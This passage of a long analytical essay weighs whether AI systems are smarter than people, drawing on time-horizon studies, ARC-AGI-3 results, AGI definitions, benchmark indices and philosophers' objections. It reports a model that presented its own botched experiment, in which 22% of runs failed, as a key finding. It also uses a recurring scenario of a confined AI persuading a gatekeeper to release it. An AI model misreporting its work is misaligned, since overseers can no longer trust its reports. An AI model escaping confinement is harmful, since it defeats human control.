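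The proofs should be compared with the work of at least a large research community. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year, though an agent-hour isn't the same as a person's hour. The commentary's defence that no one person can do everything therefore undermines its case, because no one agent produced the proofs. Another commenter at Leiter Reports complained more generally that the models have data, memory and energy that no human has, and likened the comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it with a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight.

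The complaint seems fair as a point about efficiency, but Chen and colleagues would answer that efficiency isn't part of intelligence. Resources also can't be the whole explanation, because ten thousand average people wouldn't have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours or even 88 years.

Medicine provides a more direct comparison with individuals. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. A generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist, but the system was also more accurate on more typical emergency cases, at 80% to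 the physicians' 47%. Since physicians are already far better at diagnosis than most people, this is about as good as evidence for the weak claim gets, although it covers only one task and the patients were simulated.

### How long a task can AI do?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that is closer to ordinary work. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. The systems usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. In the standard model, the chance $p$ that a system completes a task falls with the time $t$ that the task takes a person:

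$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the system's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. A system with a 27-hour horizon can't be trusted with a 27-hour task, since it would fail half the time. With $\beta = 1$, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of under seven hours. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the system itself runs.

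Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

Others have checked how reliable these figures are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 systems to test whether longer tasks are harder for AI. Difficulty barely rises with length between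 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons therefore required little improvement in ability, but this doesn't apply to the recent growth, which is all well above 30 minutes.

These corrections matter little for the comparison with "many people". Most adults can't program, so their own time horizon on METR's software tasks would be close to zero with any method. Time horizons are strong evidence for the weak claim in software but provide little evidence about anything else.

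### Can behaviour show intelligence at all?

Some philosophers think the whole list is irrelevant. Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, asks readers to imagine a look-up table that pairs every possible typed input with a suitable reply. It could pass any typed test, but nobody would think it intelligent.

Such a table couldn't exist, because 30 keys allow about $5 \times 10^{147}$ messages of just 100 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin knows this and answers that it doesn't matter, because if something unintelligent could in principle produce the right behaviour, then intelligence can't just consist in producing it.

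That seems right, but Chen and colleagues only need behaviour to be good *evidence* of intelligence. Maudlin separately argues against this, saying that when we infer intelligence from a person's sensible talk, we also rely on knowing that the person has a human brain and grew up as we did. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that people have been filling the shops with convincing fakes. We know that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so we should be more careful about inferring intelligence from what they write.

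A reader asked whether any level of performance would change Maudlin's mind. Maudlin said that output alone would not, and added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs needn't be larger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about. The size of a lookup table also matters more than Maudlin allows. A system that fits in a building and answers questions nobody has asked before must work the answers out somehow rather than look them up, and the more varied the questions, the fewer unintelligent ways there are to do that.

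Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, raises a different objection to the comparison. The original commentary treats people and models as two black boxes and judges both by their outputs. Vannacci calls this symmetry "fictitious" because only the human mind is a black box. People built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, whereas we have no alternative explanation for human behaviour. Establishing artificial general intelligence would therefore require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

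We probably don't know the mechanism in the relevant sense. Leon Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". We can know that training rewards good predictions without knowing how a model finds a proof, just as we can know that evolution rewards reproduction without knowing how a person does algebra. Vannacci's test is also very hard to pass. Every machine has some mechanism that fully accounts for what it does, so a machine could count as intelligent only while we didn't know how it worked. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, humans would fail the same test. Vannacci could reply that humans are exempt because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then the test no longer treats humans and machines alike.

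This dispute matters very little to the gatekeeper, because a look-up table containing the best possible reply to everything a gatekeeper might type would escape confinement as easily as a real mind would.

### Goals, bodies and slow learning

Other objections concern things that people have and language models seem to lack, such as autonomy. Chen and colleagues accept that the models don't form their own goals, and that even AI agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that answers accurately but only when asked.

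A commenter at Leiter Reports thinks this fails for *general* intelligence. General ability includes coping with new situations in which nobody has specified the task, so the system has to decide for itself what is worth doing. On this view, a model without goals is a very versatile tool, and the intelligence belongs to its user. Another commenter answers that models which reason step by step already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end, and that companies probably chose not to give models independent goals because they want predictable products.

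An AI's ability to set subgoals doesn't fully answer the objection about autonomy, because the user still supplies the final goal. But many people work toward goals that someone else chose, and they aren't usually considered less intelligent for it. Lack of autonomy matters more for predicting whether a confined AI would try to escape than for judging how intelligent it is.

On whether intelligence requires a body, the commentary cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien that talks to us by radio. We would call both intelligent. But Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that the commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and some of those involve controlling a body. The alien might therefore be intelligent without meeting the definition.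 Story is right about the definition. Leaving out physical tasks would fix it, but "almost all cognitive tasks" would then cover fewer tasks. This change doesn't affect the weak claim, and a confined AI can send text without a body.

A better version of the worry is about experience. Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, argues that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. They learn from written opinions, which often leave out the judges' real reasons, such as their views on policy. A reader answered that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The distinction is useful, though either problem can lead to the same bad advice.

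Children learn words and concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the gap between a child and a model is too large for this comparison, and thinks that the child recognises a pattern while the model only accumulates data. The chess example works for the weak claim, which is only about how good a system is at a task now. It works less well for the strong claim, because people often use "smart" to mean quick to learn.

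### What happens at work

If AI systems were smarter than many people overall, one might expect them to be able to do many people's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models some of its regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been discarded.

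Some of the failures did not come from a lack of knowledge. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 crammed far too much information into a graphic it had to design, even though it could look at many examples of Epoch's style.

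Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's composite index of many benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by humans. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

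A score of zero tasks understates what the models can do. In October Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the group keeps removing tasks that models can do, the models will keep scoring zero.

The standard is also high, because Epoch hires capable researchers and designers. Many people would do worse than 82% at those jobs. The study is therefore good evidence against the view that AI can replace such experts, but weak evidence against the view that it is smarter than many people. A fairer test of the strong claim would give the same tasks to ordinary adults, with some training and a few weeks to settle in. They would probably write worse code than the models, but some might have noticed that a fifth of the experiment hadn't run.

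AI companies' internal figures show the same gap between tests and work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of very roughly three hours, far below METR's 27 hours. The agents do well at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that for 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

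One likely reason is that METR's headline tasks have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models directly on such problems. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored and found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

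Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, tries to describe this mixture in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business and got a plan that would have been impressive from a team of MBA students. He also asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it did work that he thinks would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it never noticed one by itself.

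Mollick calls this "almost" artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. This is close to the weak claim, except that it compares AI with experts rather than with most people. But his definition explicitly excludes interacting with other people, so a system could fully meet it and still be bad at persuading a gatekeeper.

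## The view that people and AI systems do not fit on one scale

Some people think there is no right way to weigh AI systems' weaknesses against their strengths. They can accept that AI systems win olympiad medals and fail at office work, but they deny that these facts place AI systems on a single scale with people.

### Four readings of "smarter than"

"A is smarter than B" can mean that A is better at one task, at most tasks, at every task, or on an average weighted by how much each task matters. Suppose an AI scores at the 99th, 95th, 40th and 20th percentiles of human performance on four tests, and a person scores at the 50th percentile on each.

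| Reading | Who is smarter? |
| --- | --- |
| Better at one task | The AI on two of the tests, the person on the other two |
| Better at most tasks | Neither, since each leads on two |
| Better at every task | Neither |
| Higher weighted average | It depends on the weights |

With equal weights, the AI leads by 63.5 to 50. With weights of 0.1 on each of its two best tests and 0.4 on each of the other two, it trails by 43.4 to 50. If its two best tests have a total weight of $w$, split equally, and the other two split the rest equally, its average is $97w + 30(1-w)$, which is above 50 when $w$ is more than about 0.3. So two people who agree about every test result will disagree about whether the AI is smarter than the person if one thinks those two tests cover a third of intelligence and the other thinks they cover a quarter.

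The comparison also depends on the units. On a percentile scale, an AI at the 99th percentile can gain less than one more point, so proving a famous theorem counts for barely more than being good at mathematics. One could instead measure each score in standard deviations from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the AI's deficit under the second set of weights is then only 0.04 standard deviations. Raising its best score from the 99th percentile to the 99.99th would put it ahead by 0.10 standard deviations, but it would still trail by more than six points on the percentile scale.

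People usually weight abilities to suit a purpose. An employer hiring a bookkeeper cares about arithmetic and honesty, and not much about poetry. When a gatekeeper is guarding a confined AI, almost all the weight belongs on persuasion, so it hardly matters whether the gatekeeper or the AI has the higher overall average.

### What an IQ score means for a chatbot

IQ ranks people against other people, so it is not a ready-made scale for comparing them with AI systems. Psychologists originally calculated it by dividing a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests instead fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15 (Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007). An IQ of 115 means that someone did better than about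 84% of the comparison group.

Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* ranks chatbots on what looks like the IQ scale used for people. Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT 5.4 Pro (Vision) share the top score of 145. In the 2025 ranking, OpenAI's o3 led with 135 and the vision version of GPT-4o scored 63. About one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more, and fewer than one in a hundred has an IQ of 63 or less.

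These scores may accurately record how many puzzles each chatbot solved. But an IQ score is useful mainly because it predicts other things, such as how well a person will do at school. These predictions work because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The evidence for them, like the norms, comes from people and may not apply to chatbots. A person with an IQ of 63 would usually struggle with schoolwork, whereas GPT-4o could write essays and working computer programs. A chatbot that scores 145 may also have weaknesses that hardly anyone with that IQ has.

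Some questions also test something different when a machine answers them. Legg and Hutter note that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for a computer. Repeating a long string of digits, for example, is a useful test of a person because people find it hard.

Another problem is that a language model's training data may have included the test's questions and answers, or many discussions of them. A psychologist would discard a person's result after learning that they had studied the answer key. Unpublished questions help, but the model may still have seen thousands of similar puzzles, which few of the people whose scores were used to set the norms had. The norms are also less reliable for very high scores. A sample of 2,000 people would include only about three with an IQ of at least 145, so there is very little data for distinguishing 145 from 150.

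### A scale for every possible agent

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a human comparison group. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions.
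- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with new information and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
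- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter base this rule on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 presumably continues with 10, but the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. A test that marks 10 as correct therefore rewards the use of Occam's razor.

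This definition puts every agent on one scale, and some of the rankings are surprising. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that remembers which actions have worked in each situation ranks higher because it can make some progress in a huge number of simple environments.

Universal intelligence is therefore a weighted average over infinitely many tasks, and people can dispute its weights too. An environment with 20 more bits of complexity gets about a millionth of the weight. Describing a human gatekeeper would take a very long program, so an agent's skill at persuading one would add almost nothing to its score. The complexity also depends on the programming language used. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language alters the complexity by at most a constant, which they expect to be small for reasonable choices. But even a 20-bit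 change could alter a weight by a factor of a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

A usable test is also hard to build because no program can calculate $K$ exactly for every environment, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The formula shows that a single scale is possible in principle, but it doesn't establish whether a particular chatbot is smarter than a particular accountant.

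### Learning quickly from little

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who are good at running tend to be good at swimming, so it makes sense to call one person fitter than another, but even the fittest person on Earth couldn't survive on Venus. Human minds are specialised in a similar way. People can find a short route between a few points on a map almost as well as possible, but they do badly when asked for the longest route, and they can hardly navigate in four dimensions. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that for now human tasks are the only sensible choice.

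Chollet also separates intelligence from skill. Developers can increase a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge about it or by training on enormous amounts of data. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, allowing for how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose two players start with similar knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after a million. By this definition, they are equally skilled but the first is more intelligent. Chen and colleagues would treat the two as equal, like the chess masters in their example.

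ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks based on Chollet's idea. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people have more or less from birth, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. In the third edition, ARC-AGI-3, the player gets an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions and has to discover the rules and the aim. The benchmark measures whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs.

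ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, on ARC-AGI-3. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is somewhat harder to beat than an average person would be, because it leaves out people who failed the level.

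AI systems quickly overtook people on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports earlier scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The latest scores in ARC Prize's *Results* are 100% for GPT-6.2 (17 November 2026), 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November) and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November).

The leading models now beat typical people on a test built around Chollet's definition. This is much better evidence for the "smarter" claim than a high score on a knowledge test, and it weakens the objection that AI systems only look clever because they have already seen everything. But the number of actions measures only the experience a player gets inside the game. Chollet's full definition would also count the vast amount of text a model has trained on and the decades a human player has spent handling objects and perhaps playing video games. ARC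 Prize defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

A person also has to remember what they learned in one task when they return to it weeks later. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that, in a test based on a board game, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a harder test of the same ability, presents a long stream of puzzles in which old tasks return in new forms after a gap. It then freezes the system and tests it on fresh versions of those tasks and on 100 tasks that were not in the stream. It found significant shortcomings in how much ready-made systems learn in unfamiliar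 domains.

### Ten abilities and one total

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to go together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One version has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and derived their ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth up to ten points, for a total of 100.

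| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

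These scores date from October 2025. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed GPT-5's 57% as the latest score. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher, especially on reasoning and memory.

GPT-5's score of 57% also doesn't mean that it was below most people, because the standard is a well-educated adult. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Plenty of adults would lose points on those, and on the calculus. Comparing GPT-5 with "many people" would require giving ordinary adults the same tests. The score also has a ceiling, since GPT-5 got all ten points in mathematics and a model that solves famous open problems would get the same ten.

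Other researchers have questioned the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories. Its speed adds nine points to its general intelligence score, although it can't retain anything new. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability, so a system with perfect cognitive scores and a zero for sensory and motor ability would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues count seeing and hearing but leave out touch and movement, so a system without either of those could still get 100% on their scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although psychologists didn't design the theory to reach a verdict about AI, somebody still had to choose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them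 and where to put the pass mark.

Even with equal weights, there are different ways to take an average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a strength make up for any weakness, and uses a family of averages in which this is adjustable:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores on $n$ abilities. With $p=1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, and lower values of $p$ penalise weaknesses more heavily. As $p$ approaches 0, the result becomes the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the scores), and as $p$ goes to minus infinity, it becomes the lowest score.

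Fourati calculates that GPT-5's profile gives 58% with the ordinary average and 16% with the geometric mean. Fourati prefers to average over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 24%. The 16% needs some caution because it depends on a substituted value. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for storing memories with a tiny positive number. Making that number a thousand times larger, but still tiny, would roughly double the result.

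The same choice changes the order in the four-test example, even with the weights unchanged. The AI leads by 63.5 to 50 on the ordinary average and by 52.4 to 50 on the geometric mean, but trails by 41.8 to 50 with $p=-1$. Fourati argues that weaknesses should be penalised because abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. That is plausible for a worker who has to do a whole job alone, but much less so for a team in which a person can compensate for the AI's bad memory.

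In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality, or how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks, instead of intelligence. They also warn that systems with equal averages can be very different, since one may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. Measuring generality avoids the argument over whether a hidden quality called intelligence explains the scores. It still requires weights, because generality is defined as average performance over a distribution of tasks, and somebody has to decide how often each task appears in it.

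### What a fair comparison has to fix

People who agree on the tasks, weights and type of average can still get different answers, because scores also depend on how the test is run. A language model takes a test through a harness, software that passes it the questions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The provider adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations.

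| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported the gap, but its title overstates the harness's role, since the adapter contains no knowledge of how to play the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described almost the same change for the older GPT-5.6. The change tripled that model's very low score, a large gain that still left it far below 99.9%. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would also play worse.

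Chollet's rule for what counts as fair seems sensible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Still, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's score of 100% also came from the provider adapter.

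Tools affect what both people and machines can do. In another set-up, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and other small programs for each game. The human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together. A commenter responding to Todd in *Do we already have AGI?* notes that a mathematician is far more capable with a pencil than without one, and that mathematical software makes the difference even larger. Asking whether an AI is smarter than a person therefore favors the AI considerably if it has even a pocket calculator and the person has no tools.

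The time limit and the number of attempts need to be the same too, or at least stated. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. This is an advantage if the right answer is easy to recognise, as with a computer-checked proof. It helps much less when the first answer is the one that counts, as in most conversations.

The costs of people and AI systems are hard to compare. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's best run with the standard harness and paid its human participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. But most of that fee paid for their time. Electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost about 0.067 cents per game. The human cost therefore varies by a factor of about 19,000 depending on what one counts, enough to reverse many claims about whether people or AI systems are more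 efficient.

Finally, the comparison must specify which people and which AI. Todd argues that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers don't hire random people. That's right for predicting the effects on jobs, but random people are the relevant group for the claim about "many people". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that a more capable internal model, not Astra, found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Combining the best results of several models gives an impressive set of abilities that no single system has.

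### When the weights stop mattering

People often compare one another's intelligence, although human abilities are uneven too. They call Einstein smarter than the average person, even though he may have been bad at remembering phone numbers. If uneven abilities made comparison impossible, these ordinary judgements would be meaningless.

The reply is right that unevenness alone doesn't rule out a comparison. Comparisons between people work fairly well because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the choice of weights usually matters little. Someone at the 80th, 75th, 70th and 65th percentiles on four tests is ahead of the average person under any weights. The AI in the example scores 79 points higher on its best test than on its worst, and its position changes a lot with the weights.

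An AI that led on every task would be ahead under any weights, and one that led on nearly every task would be ahead under any reasonable weights. Suppose an AI is at the 95th percentile on 98 of 100 tasks and at the 5th on the other two. It would trail an average person only if those two tasks carried more than half the total weight. With equal weights, it would stay ahead even under the harsher averages, scoring about 90 on the geometric mean and 70 with $p=-1$.

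The claim about "many people" is easier to support because it doesn't require the AI to beat an average person. In the four-test example, the AI's worst result is at the 20th percentile. If the four abilities were unrelated, about 7.5% of people would score below the AI on every test, and if they were perfectly correlated, 20% would. Either figure would mean hundreds of millions of people. But if the AI were worse than almost everyone at even one important task, almost nobody would be left in this group.

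In April 2026 Todd thought there were several such tasks, including managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, navigating visually, dealing with people who are trying to cheat the system, and learning from experience over more than about a week. He added that the best models couldn't finish a Pokémon game that children can finish. By July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 beat Pokémon FireRed. The latest models also improve with practice at a board game, which shows progress on learning.

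Benchmark percentages are a poor guide to how far AI systems still have to go. AGI Society lists Astra at 41.4% on a benchmark called AutomationBench, far below its near-perfect FrontierMath score. But hardly anyone could solve the FrontierMath problems, so Astra isn't necessarily further below human performance on AutomationBench. The remaining weaknesses are clearer in tasks that take a long time, such as the long stream of puzzles in *Continual-ARC* or the research projects at Epoch AI.

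Current AI systems probably do better than most adults on most tasks that can be set in writing and marked objectively, but worse than many adults at learning a job over months. That is well short of doing better on nearly every task. For a better estimate, researchers would need to give the same broad set of tests to one current model and a representative sample of adults, including those who would do badly.

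## What general benchmark scores measure

When people call an AI system the most intelligent in the world, they often mean that it ranks first on a composite index, which combines scores on several benchmarks into a single number. This assumes that the benchmarks measure something in common that deserves to be called intelligence. The index doesn't test persuasion, so expecting the top system to also be the best at talking a gatekeeper into releasing it from confinement assumes that persuasion depends on the same thing.

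### Two ways to build an index

Building an index requires choosing the tests, putting their scores on a common scale and deciding how much each one counts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, a weighted average of nine tests.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
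| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out office tasks across simulated apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks by typing commands | 10% |
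| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Completes scientific tasks by typing commands | 15% |
| Science | CritPt | Solves hard physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions without making things up | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very difficult academic questions | 10% |

The index depends on how test results are scaled as well as how they are weighted. AA-Briefcase gives each model an Elo rating based partly on comparisons between pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25%. A gain of 200 rating points then adds 1.5 points to the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add 3 points, as it would if the firm doubled the test's weight.

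When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1.1 of the index in August 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65, according to the firm's page on that model. The two-point difference may not mean much if the scores come from different versions of the index. For example, version 4.1.1 included a test of banking tasks that version 5.0.1 leaves out.

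Epoch AI, the research group that tried to automate some of its own work, gets the weights from the data. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind its Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 264 models. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so a simple average would punish a model for having taken the hard ones. Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams, and Epoch AI borrows its solution from educational testing. The method follows Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

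$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI) and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. Going from an ECI of 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores.

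This removes the need to choose weights, but Epoch AI still has to choose the benchmarks and adjust their scores. It rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. It also found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers and adjusted the scores to allow for them.

The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an ECI of 150 is not equivalent to an IQ of 150. Epoch AI does compare the index to an IQ test, because both aim to capture a broad ability, and says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The objection seems right, but it matters more for claims about how fast AI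 is improving than for claims about which model is best, which depend only on how the models rank.

The order at the top is uncertain too. These are the scores of some leading models in September 2026, from a data table by Epoch AI:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
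| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

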